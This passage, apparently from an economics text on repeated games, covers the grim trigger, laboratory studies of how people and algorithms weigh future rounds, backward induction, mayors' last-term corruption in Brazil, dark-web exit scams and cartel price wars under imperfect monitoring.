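| Both are always honest | 75 | 75 |
| They take turns cheating | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Both are honest, but the second cheats in every third deal | 55 | 90 |
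| Both always cheat | 30 | 30 |

Repeated dealing can sustain exploitation as well as fairness. In the third pattern the first trader knows his partner will cheat him regularly, but he accepts it because 55 is better than the 30 he would get by objecting. If the traders are patient enough, the second can cheat in almost three deals out of four before the first would do better to end the arrangement.

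The last pattern, permanent mutual cheating, is an equilibrium at every value of δ, so it remains possible even when the relationship is long and the traders are patient.

The economist Jean Tirole called the abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Economists who need a prediction usually pick an equilibrium that is efficient and treats the players alike, such as all players staying honest. Slantchev justifies this choice by noting that people may manage to coordinate on a good outcome, but he adds that this justification comes from outside game theory. Dal Bó and Fréchette are more critical because many people in laboratory experiments defect even when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

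A δ above 0.5 removes one argument for expecting the traders to cheat, but it doesn't show that they will be honest. That also depends on how likely each trader thinks it is that the other is following the grim trigger. At a δ of 0.51, each has to be about 89 per cent sure of this before honesty is worth trying. At 0.99, a chance of about one in 295 is enough.

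## How well people weigh the future in experiments

The last section gave thresholds for what a trader should do at a given δ. To test whether people act accordingly, an experimenter has to control δ, and can do so in a laboratory with just a die.

### Ending a game by chance

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the usual method for running repeated games with no fixed end in 1978. After every round, a random draw decides whether the same two people play again, and everyone knows the odds. If the chance of another round, δ, is 0.75, a series lasts four rounds on average. The experimenter pays the players for every round.

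Dal Bó and Fréchette consider several objections to the method. One is that subjects may misjudge how long a series will last, but most seem to judge it well. When Pedro Dal Bó asked people for the average length, 71 per cent gave exactly the right answer at a δ of 0.5 and 56 per cent at 0.75. Another objection is that subjects might reason back from the time the laboratory must close. If they did, cooperation should fall towards the end of a session, and there is no evidence that it does. Subjects may still expect a server crash or other interruption, which would put their own δ slightly below the announced one. Comparisons between a high and a low δ are therefore safer than tests of an exact threshold.

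The first experiments found that people responded only weakly to the future. As Roth and Murnighan raised the continuation probability δ from 0.105 to 0.5 and then to 0.895, first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 30 to 36 per cent. In a second experiment, published in 1983, the rates were 18, 37 and 29 per cent. In both experiments, subjects played against the experimenter and did not earn money in proportion to their points. The 1978 experiment gave a prize to the best player, which reduces the incentive to cooperate, because an arrangement that helps two partners equally does not put either ahead of the other.

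### An uncertain end against a known one

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, corrected both faults. He recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played each other through computer terminals and earned half a cent per point. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die in front of the others after each round to decide whether play continued, with δ set at 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Nobody met the same partner in two series, and the pairings ensured that what a student did in one series could not affect the conduct of anyone they met later. Nash had proposed a similar rotation half a century earlier, but his changed partners after every play instead of after every series.

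A higher δ also means a longer game on average, and people might cooperate more in longer games whether or not the end is uncertain. In the other sessions, Dal Bó therefore used games of exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths at his three values of δ. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices after the students had played three series under the same conditions.

| Game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
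|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot (δ = 0) | 9 | | | |
| Exactly two rounds | 13 | 7 | | |
| δ = 0.5 | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Exactly four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| δ = 0.75 | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |

Over all rounds, students cooperated 9 per cent of the time in one-shot games, 27 per cent at a δ of 0.5 and 38 per cent at 0.75. Length alone does not explain the rise. A game with a δ of 0.75 has an expected length of four rounds, but students cooperated more in it than in a game fixed at four rounds. In the fourth round, the cooperation rate was 35 per cent at a δ of 0.75 and 11 per cent in the fixed-length game, which is about the one-shot rate.

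Dal Bó also tested whether cooperation depends on the critical δ, using two prisoner's dilemmas with the same temptation payoff (100) and sucker's payoff (10). The first paid 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, so its critical δ is 0.54. The second paid 75 and 45, so its critical δ is 0.45. At a δ of 0.5, steady cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only in the second game. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds in the first game and in 19 per cent in the second.

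The students responded to a small change in payoffs in the direction the theory predicts, but even in the second game fewer than one round in five ended in mutual cooperation. A likely reason is that they doubted their partners would cooperate, since in both games cooperation is risk-dominant only when δ is at least 0.67.

Earlier play also affected how often the students cooperated. At a δ of 0.5, students who had just played one-shot games cooperated 15 per cent of the time, while those who had just played at a δ of 0.75 cooperated 38 per cent of the time. Both groups had the same odds of another round, but they differed in what they had seen other people do and probably in what they expected of the next partner.

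### Fifteen experiments pooled

Dal Bó and Fréchette later combined data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects under 32 combinations of δ and payoffs. They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round at the payoffs Roth and Murnighan used in 1978.

| Percentage cooperating in round 1 | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan, observed | 19 | 30 | 36 |
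| Pooled estimate, first series | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Pooled estimate, seventh series | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Pooled estimate, fifteenth series | 20 | 50 | 81 |

Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by only about 13 percentage points in the first series, but by 61 in the fifteenth. Newcomers cooperate about half the time almost regardless of δ, and with practice they learn to defect when the game is likely to end soon and to cooperate when it is likely to continue. Roth and Murnighan's subjects played only one series under each set of conditions, which may be why δ seemed to affect them so little. The estimate for the fifteenth series comes from fewer than half of the subjects, because many experiments stopped earlier, but cooperation was already moving in the same directions in the first few series.

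People learn partly about each other. Subjects were about 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, though they now usually had a different partner. They were also 6 points more likely to cooperate after a series of 15 rounds than after one of 5, although the length of one series doesn't help predict the length of the next.

Players often fail to cooperate even when cooperation is possible in equilibrium. In the fifteenth series, 53 per cent of subjects opened with cooperation in games where it could be an equilibrium, against 17 per cent where it could not. The assumption that players cooperate whenever they can sustain it would therefore be wrong about almost half of these experienced players. Risk dominance is a somewhat better guide, since 63 per cent opened with cooperation where it was risk dominant and 20 per cent where it was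 not.

Two of the pooled experiments, both with a δ of 0.875, show how much cooperation depends on the loss from being cheated. In the first, the gain from defecting (g) and the loss from being the only cooperator (ℓ) were both one third. In the second, g was a half and ℓ was 3.5. Cooperation was risk-dominant in both, by a wide margin in the first and a narrow one in the second. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player had to believe that the chance of a trustworthy partner was at least 5 per cent in the first experiment and 35 per cent in the second. In the seventh series, 86 per cent of players opened with cooperation in the first experiment and only about a third did in the second.

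There is good evidence that cooperation in these experiments is mostly calculated. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens in which players could make one choice if the current round was the last and another if it was not. They cooperated more when there might be another round. In other work, people who gave more money to a passive stranger also cooperated more when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but giving did not predict cooperation when it could be one.

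These experiments don't show whether people who defect at a high δ weigh the future badly or weigh it well but distrust their partner.

### A partner that always follows the grim trigger

Duffy and colleagues separated the explanations by replacing the partner with a computer program that followed the grim trigger. The subjects knew this and had to pass a quiz on how the program worked before they began. In each round, the screen showed them what the program was about to do. The payoffs were those of the two traders, so the right plan was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it was below. Subjects didn't have to guess what their partner would do, and they had little reason to be kind to it.

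Each person played 24 series, four at each of six values of δ, with δ shown on the screen throughout. The participants were 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, who took part online in late 2020; 149 American workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk; and another 101 Irvine students who took part in the laboratory in 2025. The first two groups faced mostly low values of δ, from 0.1 to 0.7, and the third faced mostly high ones, up to 0.85.

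Two of the 100 online students, one of the 149 workers and three of the laboratory students made the right choice every time, or 1 to 3 per cent of each group. A perfect score was hard to achieve, since it required 48 correct choices in the first two groups and 99 in the third. But the average scores were poor too. The online students were right about 65 per cent of the time, the workers about 60 per cent and the laboratory students 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random.

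Subjects' opening choices changed with δ, but less than they should have. The loss in the table is how much a subject can expect to give up over the series by following the wrong plan throughout.

| δ | Right plan | Expected loss from the wrong plan | Online students cooperating in round 1 | Workers | Laboratory students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Defect | 40 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| 0.4 | Defect | 15 | over half | over half | nearly half |
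| 0.7 | Cooperate | 60 | 76% | 74% | not used |
| 0.85 | Cooperate | 210 | not used | not used | 78% |

Mistakes were most common at 0.4, where they lost the fewest points. The size of the loss can't be the whole explanation, though, because the online students made fewer mistakes at 0.1 than at 0.7, where a mistake loses more points. At 0.85, more than a fifth of the laboratory students defected immediately, although they could expect 290 points from doing so and 500 from steady cooperation.

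Subjects made two kinds of mistake after the first round. The first was to cooperate after having defected. Once a subject had defected, the program defected for the rest of the series, so returning to cooperation earned the subject 15 instead of 30 and brought no later benefit. Just over half of the online students and of the workers made this mistake at least once, as did about three fifths of the laboratory students. Between a quarter and a third of each group made it in at least 3 of the 13 series that lasted more than one round. It accounted for about 6 to 11 per cent of the choices in which it was possible, and it became rarer with practice but did not disappear.

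The second was to cooperate for a while and then defect in the round that the subject guessed would be the last. Duffy and his co-authors call this end-timing. One laboratory student tried it repeatedly. In one series with a δ of 0.85, the student cooperated five times and defected in the sixth round, which turned out to be the last, and so earned 45 points more than by cooperating throughout. Two series later the student again defected in the sixth round, but the series lasted fifteen rounds. From the sixth round on, the student earned 120 once and 30 nine times, a total of 390, compared with the 750 that continued cooperation would have earned.

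Guessing when a series will end cannot work on average, because a series that has lasted five rounds is no more likely to end soon than one that has just begun. At a δ of 0.85, a player can always expect between five and six more rounds, so defecting gains 45 points and loses about 255. The mistake resembles a gambler's belief that a number is due because it has not come up lately. It became more common with experience, rising from 10 to 14 per cent of series among the online students between the first and second halves of the session. A few people in the first two groups got lucky and earned more than they would have with the right plan. In the third group, where the series were longer, nobody did, and 86 per cent could have earned more by cooperating in every round, whatever δ was.

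### Whether people think in single rounds

A subject who treated each round as a one-shot game would have defected every time. Only one online student and one worker did so, out of 249 people in the first two groups. Ten people cooperated every time. In the first round, the online students cooperated in about 48 per cent of series and the workers in about 52 per cent, when the right figure was 33 per cent. Their most common error was to act as though the game would continue when it would probably end immediately.

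That excess cooperation depends partly on the mixture of games. Defecting was right in two thirds of the series that these groups played, so people who choose somewhat erratically will cooperate too often on average. The laboratory students, for whom cooperating was right in two thirds of the series, cooperated too much at low values of δ and too little at high ones. People in all three groups cooperated more when the future mattered more, but they adjusted too little.

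Duffy and his co-authors explain this by inattention. In their model, a person starts with a default view of how well cooperation usually pays, formed outside the laboratory, and adjusts it using an imprecise impression of the game in front of them. The less precise the impression, the more the person relies on the default. They tested this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People with high scores earned more and rarely cooperated after defecting. Among people with low scores, those who described themselves as patient cooperated more often, which suggests they were falling back on a general habit. Only the high scorers' cooperation declined as a series went on, so a better grasp of the game may also encourage people to defect on a guess that the series is about to end.

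It is less clear how far these mistakes carry over to dealings between people. Duffy and his co-authors doubt that anyone would make fewer errors if they also had to wonder about a partner. I expect at least one exception. Returning to cooperation is a mistake against a program that never forgives, but it is how people repair a relationship with someone who does.

 The habit would serve them well against a tit-for-tat partner, for example, which is one reason the experimenters did not use one.

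Cooperation also rose more with δ when the online students played a program, which removed doubt about the partner. Duffy and his co-authors used Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates to predict how people would play each other at the same values of δ. As δ rose from 0.1 to 0.7, predicted first-round cooperation rose from 46 to 56 per cent among beginners, and from 16 to 63 per cent after 25 series. Against the program, the online students went from 10 to 76 per cent. Distrust therefore probably explains some of the defection between human partners at a high δ, but not all of it, because some students still defected against the program.

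### Algorithms and language models as players

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value after each possible outcome of the previous round. δ is part of the formula that updates the estimate, so the programs cannot misread it as a person might. Two programs trained against each other until neither had changed its behaviour for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed.

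At the standard settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all 12 combinations of δ and payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at a δ of 0.75 with a middling reward for cooperation, where people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the programs less than 1 per cent, even though cooperation was risk-dominant and the programs had the exact value of δ. When the programs experimented much more during training, they cooperated more than people by 2 to 4 percentage points, but only at a δ of 0.95 with the two higher rewards.

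The programs also cooperated differently from people, who mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The programs used tit-for-tat too, but hardly ever grim trigger when the same pair trained together throughout. Some learned to cooperate only after a round in which both had defected, so two such programs alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection. When programs trained with changing partners in larger groups, that pattern disappeared and grim trigger became common.

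Language models show a different weakness. Many cooperate readily but respond little to the prospect of another round. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of seven small open-weight models the same record of past play and told them either that this was the final round or that there was a 99 per cent chance of another. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated 61 per cent of the time in the final round and 64 per cent when another round was likely. Dal Bó's students had cooperated 11 per cent of the time in the last round of a game they knew would last four rounds. The prospect of more rounds made a large difference to the models in only two of the seven games, one of them about restraint in using a shared resource.

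Someone who weighs the future can still benefit from a partner that cooperates readily. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated games at a δ of 0.8, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. The model opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten series and rarely defected first. Without any chat, people cooperated with it in only 49 per cent of rounds, although the payoffs made cooperation risk-dominant from a δ of 0.65. When they could exchange messages with it once before each series, they cooperated in 84 per cent of rounds. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The payoffs and the odds of another round were the same in each case, so chatting probably raised cooperation by settling what each side could expect of the other.

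## Checking for a known last round

The calculations with δ assume that another deal is always possible. Suppose instead that the two traders know from the start that they will deal exactly ten times.

### Reasoning back from the tenth deal

In the tenth deal neither trader has any future business to protect. Cheating is again the dominant choice, so both cheat whatever happened in the first nine deals. Each can foresee this during the ninth deal, so he knows that being honest then won't make his partner honest in the tenth, and both cheat in the ninth too. The same argument applies to the eighth deal and every earlier one. Each trader ends up with 300, but would have earned 750 if both had stayed honest. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it predicts cheating in every deal whether there are ten deals or a thousand.

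The traders would reach the same point if each tried to start cheating just before the other. If both plan to be honest for nine deals and cheat in the tenth, each earns 705. A trader who expects this can cheat from the ninth deal onwards and earn 750. If each expects the other to start in the ninth, each can gain 45 by starting in the eighth, and so on.

The argument depends on what the traders believe about each other. In the tenth deal, a trader only needs to know his own interests. In the ninth, he must also be sure that his partner will see that cheating pays in the tenth. In the eighth, he must also be sure that his partner is sure of the same thing about him. Each step back adds another layer of belief, so the argument for cheating in the first deal needs nine layers. Theorists therefore assume common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both traders are rational, both know it, both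 know that the other knows it, and so on without limit.

A small doubt about the partner is enough to upset this. Over ten deals, a trader who follows the grim trigger earns 360 more than a trader who always cheats if the partner also follows it, and 15 less if the partner always cheats. The grim trigger is therefore the better of these two plans if there is more than a 4 per cent chance that the partner follows it. Even a purely selfish trader can then have reason to be honest until near the end, because he is unsure what type of person his partner is.

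### When the end is uncertain

If a random draw after each deal determines whether there will be another, no deal is known to be the last, so backward induction has no starting point. The calculation with δ applies again, and steady honesty can be an equilibrium even if the series lasts only ten deals on average.

This works only if the traders know of no upper limit on the number of deals. Suppose they use the same random draw but will stop after the twentieth deal if they get that far. Both would cheat in the twentieth, so neither has a reason to be honest in the nineteenth, and the same reasoning again applies to every earlier deal, back to the first. This holds even though only about one series in seven would reach the twentieth deal. Few people would reason this far, and laboratory subjects don't seem to reason back from closing time.

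Backward induction also requires both traders to know which deal is the last. If the first trader has privately decided to retire after the tenth deal, while the second still thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of another, the second has no reason to stop being honest. The first can be honest for nine deals and cheat on the tenth, which earns him 795 and leaves his partner with 690.

### When the last deal can end in two ways

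Backward induction also depends on the single deal having only one equilibrium. Suppose the traders can send their parcels through an agent, who inspects both before passing them on and whose fee reduces each trader's payoff to 60. If only one trader uses the agent, the deal falls through and each gets 20. Mutual cheating is still an equilibrium, because a trader who switches alone gets at most 20 instead of 30. But both using the agent is now an equilibrium too, because a trader who switches alone gets 20 instead of 60.

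With ten deals, the traders can now agree to be honest without the agent in the first eight and to use him in the last two. They also agree that if either cheats, both will cheat in every remaining deal. A trader who cheats in the eighth deal gains 45 but then loses 30 in each of the last two, for a net loss of 15. Cheating earlier loses more. Under this agreement each trader earns 720, compared with 600 if they use the agent every time and 300 if they always cheat. Using the agent only in the last deal would not be enough, because a trader who cheated in the ninth would gain 45 and lose only 30.

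The plan works because the traders can make a good outcome at the end depend on good conduct earlier. Like the grim trigger, it deters less if the traders expect to forgive a breach. Some stage games, such as the stag hunt, need no such plan because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single encounter. In one account, the trench truces were a game of this kind, so a truce could hold even in a last round that everyone knew about.

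### How people play when they know the end

Dal Bó's students cooperated in 35 per cent of first rounds when they knew a game would last four rounds, although backward induction predicts no cooperation. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) pools data on 340 subjects from five earlier experiments, including Dal Bó's, to test whether practice brings people closer to that prediction. In each experiment, people played several games of fixed length and changed partners after each game.

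Selten and Stoecker reported in 1986 that people began defecting earlier as they gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller reported in 1993 that they began later. The pooled data contain both patterns. With experience, average cooperation rose in games of more than eight rounds and fell in games of fewer than eight.

Embrey and colleagues suspected that the length of the game mattered mainly because it changes what cooperation is worth. A longer game offers more rounds of joint cooperation, but someone who stops cooperating after being cheated still risks only one bad round. They measured this by the belief a player needs before the grim trigger is a better choice than constant defection. For a game of H rounds it is

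ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g),

where g is again the gain from defecting on a cooperator and ℓ the loss from being the only one to cooperate. For the two traders, the required belief is 100 per cent with two deals, one in seven with four, and 4 per cent with ten. These figures match those for an open-ended series of the same average length, because the comparison leaves out the option of cheating only at the end.

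In an experiment at New York University, each student played either four-round or eight-round games, with either "easy" or "difficult" payoffs. The difficult payoffs gave a player more for defecting against a cooperator and less for cooperating with a defector. Most students played 30 games. The researchers chose the payoffs so that, for cooperation to be worthwhile, a student needed the same belief about how likely the partner was to cooperate in the difficult eight-round game as in the easy four-round game.

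| Payoffs | Rounds | Belief needed for cooperation | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | Mostly between 40% and 60% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | Mostly between 40% and 60% |
| Difficult | 4 | Over 80% | Soon fell to about 20% |

First-round cooperation was statistically indistinguishable between the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game matched to it. Many researchers had supposed that people cooperate more in longer games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. If so, students should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. The experiment doesn't settle whether Nash was right that a hundred rounds are too many to reason through.

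The students learned to defect in the last round, where cooperation became rare in all four games. The decline then spread to the round before, and then to the one before that. By the end of a session, most students were using what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy, which means cooperating until a certain round or until the other player defects, and defecting from then on. In games of eight or more rounds, fewer than half of the students played in a way that fitted this strategy in their first series. By the last series, more than three quarters did in all but one experimental condition.

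This explains why earlier studies disagreed. Beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. As they settle on a threshold, they stop defecting in the early rounds, which raises cooperation. They also learn to defect slightly before their partners do, which lowers cooperation in the late rounds. Average cooperation can therefore rise or fall depending on the payoffs, the length of the game and when the experiment ends.

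Play moves in the direction that backward induction predicts, but slowly. Among pairs who began the easy eight-round game by cooperating, the most common round for the first defection moved earlier by about one round every ten series. First-round cooperation had not started to fall after 30 series. The researchers then fitted a learning model to each student and simulated much longer sessions. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80 per cent after 1,000 series, while in the other three games it soon fell below 10 per cent. When the simulated students from the easy eight-round game received the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10 per cent within 50 series. The payoffs therefore seem to explain the difference better than the way each group learned.

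The estimated earnings from each plan are more useful for choosing a plan than the equilibrium. Early in the session, the most profitable plan against the students in the easy eight-round game was to start defecting in round 7 or 8. By the end of the session, it was to start in round 5 or 6. In the difficult eight-round game, it was to defect from the start. Relative to what cooperation adds, the traders' gain from cheating is the same as in the easy game, and their loss from being cheated is smaller. With eight or ten deals, they could reasonably begin honestly and take precautions only in the last few.

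### Mayors in their last term

Voters can punish a corrupt mayor by refusing to re-elect him, but not if the law bars him from standing again. In Brazil, a 1997 constitutional amendment allowed mayors to serve two consecutive terms, but not three. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited their use of federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the audit reports to compare 270 municipalities with first-term mayors to 206 with second-term mayors.

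They read each report and added up the money involved in rigged procurement, diversion of funds and inflated invoices. The total was 5.5 per cent of the audited funds under first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors. By their estimate, mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent less. The gap widened from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points when they compared only municipalities in the same state and the same lottery and allowed for differences between mayors and between towns.

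The lottery chose which towns were audited, but mayors reached a second term by winning re-election, and voters who re-elect their mayors may be more tolerant of corruption. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared narrow wins with narrow losses among the 328 municipalities where the sitting mayor had run again in 2000, since the result of a very close election is nearly a matter of chance. The estimated gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, though the smallest estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

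Second-term mayors might also steal more because they are more skilled politicians or have had more time to learn how. But the gap remained when they were compared only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and when they were compared only with first-term mayors who had already held local office. Learning also can't easily explain why the gap was about 9 points in towns without local media but small in towns with local media or a public prosecutor.

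Strict backward induction would predict theft in both terms. If voters knew that every mayor would steal in his second term, they would have no reason to reward good conduct in the first, and he would have no reason to behave well. In the model Ferraz and Finan use, voters don't know which mayors are honest, so a corrupt mayor can win a second term by behaving well in the first. A second term is also not always a mayor's last. Of the mayors serving a second term in 2001–2004, 12 per cent won the office back in 2008 after a term away, and 9 per cent ran for higher office. Such prospects would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the effect of a truly final term.

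Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, repeated the comparison with 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. The reports total about 185,000 pages, so the researchers used the language model GPT-4 to extract the figures. GPT-4's measure of the share of money involved in corruption correlated with Ferraz and Finan's at 0.47. Human coders' measures correlated with each other at 0.48 to 0.71, so part of the disagreement comes from how hard the reports are to classify.

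Over the whole period, auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under a first-term mayor. The share of money and the number of cases were also lower, but those differences could be due to chance, as could the gap in close elections. Dahis and colleagues found a gap in the same direction as the original study's for the 2003–2004 audits, a gap close to zero from 2005 to 2012, and a large gap again from 2013 to 2015.

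They found some support for two explanations. The Workers' Party grew quickly and may have screened its new candidates less carefully, which would have made first-term mayors more corrupt. Prosecution also became more likely for mayors elected in 2004 and 2008, and less likely for those elected in 2012. Courts, unlike voters, can punish a mayor after his last term, so a final term should matter less when prosecution is a serious threat. The timing fits this explanation but can't prove it, because other things changed in the same years.

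### Markets that close with their customers' money

A mayor's last term is public knowledge, but the owner of a dark-web market can choose his last day and keep it secret. These markets sell drugs and other illicit goods, usually for Bitcoin, and customers often leave money on deposit. In an exit scam, the owner shuts the site and keeps that money. *Counterfeits on Darknet Markets* (2022) notes that some owners also control the escrow service, which holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive, so they can take that money as well.

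In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) traced 31 dark web marketplaces from 2011 to 2019. Seven were still operating at the end of that period. Of the 24 that had closed, 12 ended in exit scams, police raided 9, and the owners of 3 shut them down voluntarily. Owners therefore took the money in 12 of the 15 closures they chose themselves. The administrator of Sheep Marketplace, for example, vanished in 2013 with 100 million dollars.

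These owners had held their customers' money for months or years before they took it. A market's owner earns a fee on each sale, and he gives up all future fees if he steals the deposits. Theft pays once the deposits are worth more than the fees he still expects to collect. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years* (2026), Incognito Market charged 5 per cent on each sale and brought its owner, Rui-Siang Lin, more than 6 million dollars in profit. He closed it in March 2024 and stole at least 1 million dollars of deposits. At the average rate of profit, that was roughly seven months' income if he had been collecting since the site opened in 2020, or about four if he started when he took charge in 2022. Theft would have paid if he expected the site to survive for less time than that. He also tried to extort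 payments from users by threatening to publish their records, which he could hardly have done while he still wanted their business.

An owner's estimate of how long the site will survive can change quickly. Police seized the Archetyp market on June 16, 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts*, users of its rival Abacus began to report trouble withdrawing money later that month. The administrator blamed an attack on the site and an influx of users from Archetyp, and Abacus went offline in early July. Archetyp's closure could have made theft more attractive by suggesting that the police might come for Abacus next and by bringing in new deposits. The evidence about motive is circumstantial, and TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, acknowledges in *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* that police may have seized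 the site secretly.

Exit scams did not drive customers away from dark-web markets as a whole. Five days after a closure, about 85 per cent of the users who would normally have returned were using another market. Total trade recovered within nine days on average.

Staying honest and accepting one bad deal at the end can be sensible, as the two traders' payoffs show. Suppose a trader expects that one deal in ten will be his partner's last and that his partner will cheat in it. He can expect 690 over the series if he is always honest, but only 381 if he starts cheating now, because he loses the honest deals that would probably have come first. He can also limit his loss in that last deal by keeping little money on deposit. The same precaution makes sense with a seller on an ordinary site such as eBay who may be about to leave.

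### Scoring players against an end they did not know

The opposite mistake is to apply backward induction to players who don't know when the game will end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected this mistake in their own paper, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They had seven language models play several games against each other, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players could exchange messages. In the first version of the paper, they compared the models' choices with defection in every round, the prediction for a game whose last round everyone knows, so a model that kept cooperating appeared to depart from equilibrium.

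The first version described a game whose length was drawn at random from 7 to 15 rounds, and the players knew the maximum. Backward induction would apply to that game, as it does to the traders who must stop by the twentieth deal. When the researchers checked what they had run, they found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds and that the models' prompt included the current round number but not how many rounds would follow.

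In the second version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore treat the game as one with an unknown end. The payoffs were 5 for temptation, 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 0 for the sucker, so g is 1 and the critical δ is 0.5, the same as for the two traders. Two models could cooperate in equilibrium if both estimated the chance of another round to be at least 50 per cent. The models cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of valid responses, through to round 15. This was consistent with equilibrium play, although the same choices had looked like a failure of strategic reasoning.

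The models may also have cooperated out of habit. The small models that Liu and colleagues tested did so even in a round they were told was the last. Telling the players how many rounds they will play would help show whether they were taking future rounds into account.

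## Checking who finds out

In the calculations so far, each trader has known at once whether his partner cheated, but that is often unrealistic. A jeweller's customer may never learn that a stone is synthetic, and a homeowner may take years to discover that a builder skimped on the foundations. The prospect of later deals can deter cheating only if somebody notices it and the people who will deal with the cheat next find out.

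### When a cheat can go unnoticed

Suppose a partner notices a cheat with probability q and never suspects an honest trader. If he notices, both traders cheat in every later deal, as under the grim trigger. If he doesn't, they carry on as before. A trader who cheats once gains 45 today. With probability q he then loses 45 in each later deal, and he can expect δ/(1 − δ) of those. Honesty pays when

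45 × q × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 45.

This simplifies to qδ ≥ 1 − δ, or

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

| Chance that the partner notices (q) | Later deals needed to deter cheating | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 |

A trader who cheats once without being caught faces the same choice in the next deal, so cheating until caught pays under exactly the same conditions as cheating once. For other payoffs, the threshold is g/(g + q).

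Poor detection matters most to people who deal with each other rarely. At the invented rates used earlier, a partner who notices one in ten instances of cheating can still keep a trader honest if they deal monthly (δ = 0.97). If they deal yearly (δ = 0.73), even noticing one in four is not enough.

Delay has a similar effect. If the first bad parcel shows its fault only after the third deal, a trader can cheat three times before his partner reacts. Honesty is then the better choice only if δ³ is at least one half, or δ at least about 0.79.

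### False alarms

Parcels also arrive damaged when nobody has cheated. Suppose δ is 0.9, a cheat always leads to a complaint, and one deal in twenty leads to a complaint even when both traders are honest. The payoff of 75 already allows for these accidents, and nobody invents a complaint. If the traders ignore complaints, cheating pays. If both respond to a complaint by cheating for two deals and then return to honesty, cheating at any other time doesn't pay, and each earns about 71.5 per deal on average. Under the grim trigger, the average falls to 61.

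The traders therefore punish each other from time to time even though both have been honest. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, found the same thing in a model of a cartel. The firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each sees the market price but not the others' output, so a low price could mean that a rival has overproduced or that demand has fallen. If the price drops below an agreed trigger price, then for a fixed number of periods they all produce what they would in a one-shot game, after which they go back to restricting output. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes such a price war more likely, and the cartel holds together when the two effects balance.

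No firm ever overproduces in this equilibrium, so all the firms know that weak demand starts every price war. They fight anyway because overproducing would be profitable if low prices didn't lead to a war. Once a war has begun, each firm's best reply is to produce at the one-shot level, since the others are doing so.

The wars reduce profits, so the cartel usually does best by restricting output a little less than a monopolist would. Firms then have less to gain from overproducing, and shorter or rarer wars can deter them. In Green and Porter's example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks and each war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel would fight about once a year and spend a fifth of its time at war.

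### Price at cost, or price wars

In a one-shot model of such markets, by contrast, two sellers are enough to eliminate profit. Suppose two firms sell identical goods, have the same costs and set prices once, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. At any price above cost, each firm could take the whole market by charging slightly less, so in equilibrium both charge exactly what the goods cost them.

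If the firms set prices repeatedly, they could instead both charge the monopoly price and share the profit. A firm that undercuts collects the whole profit once and nothing afterwards, so it gains half of the monopoly profit today and loses half in every later period. The critical δ is therefore 0.5, the same as for the two traders. With ten firms it is 0.9. Firms that can change their prices every week have a δ very close to 1, so impatience is hardly an obstacle. It is harder to tell whether they would notice a rival's price cut.

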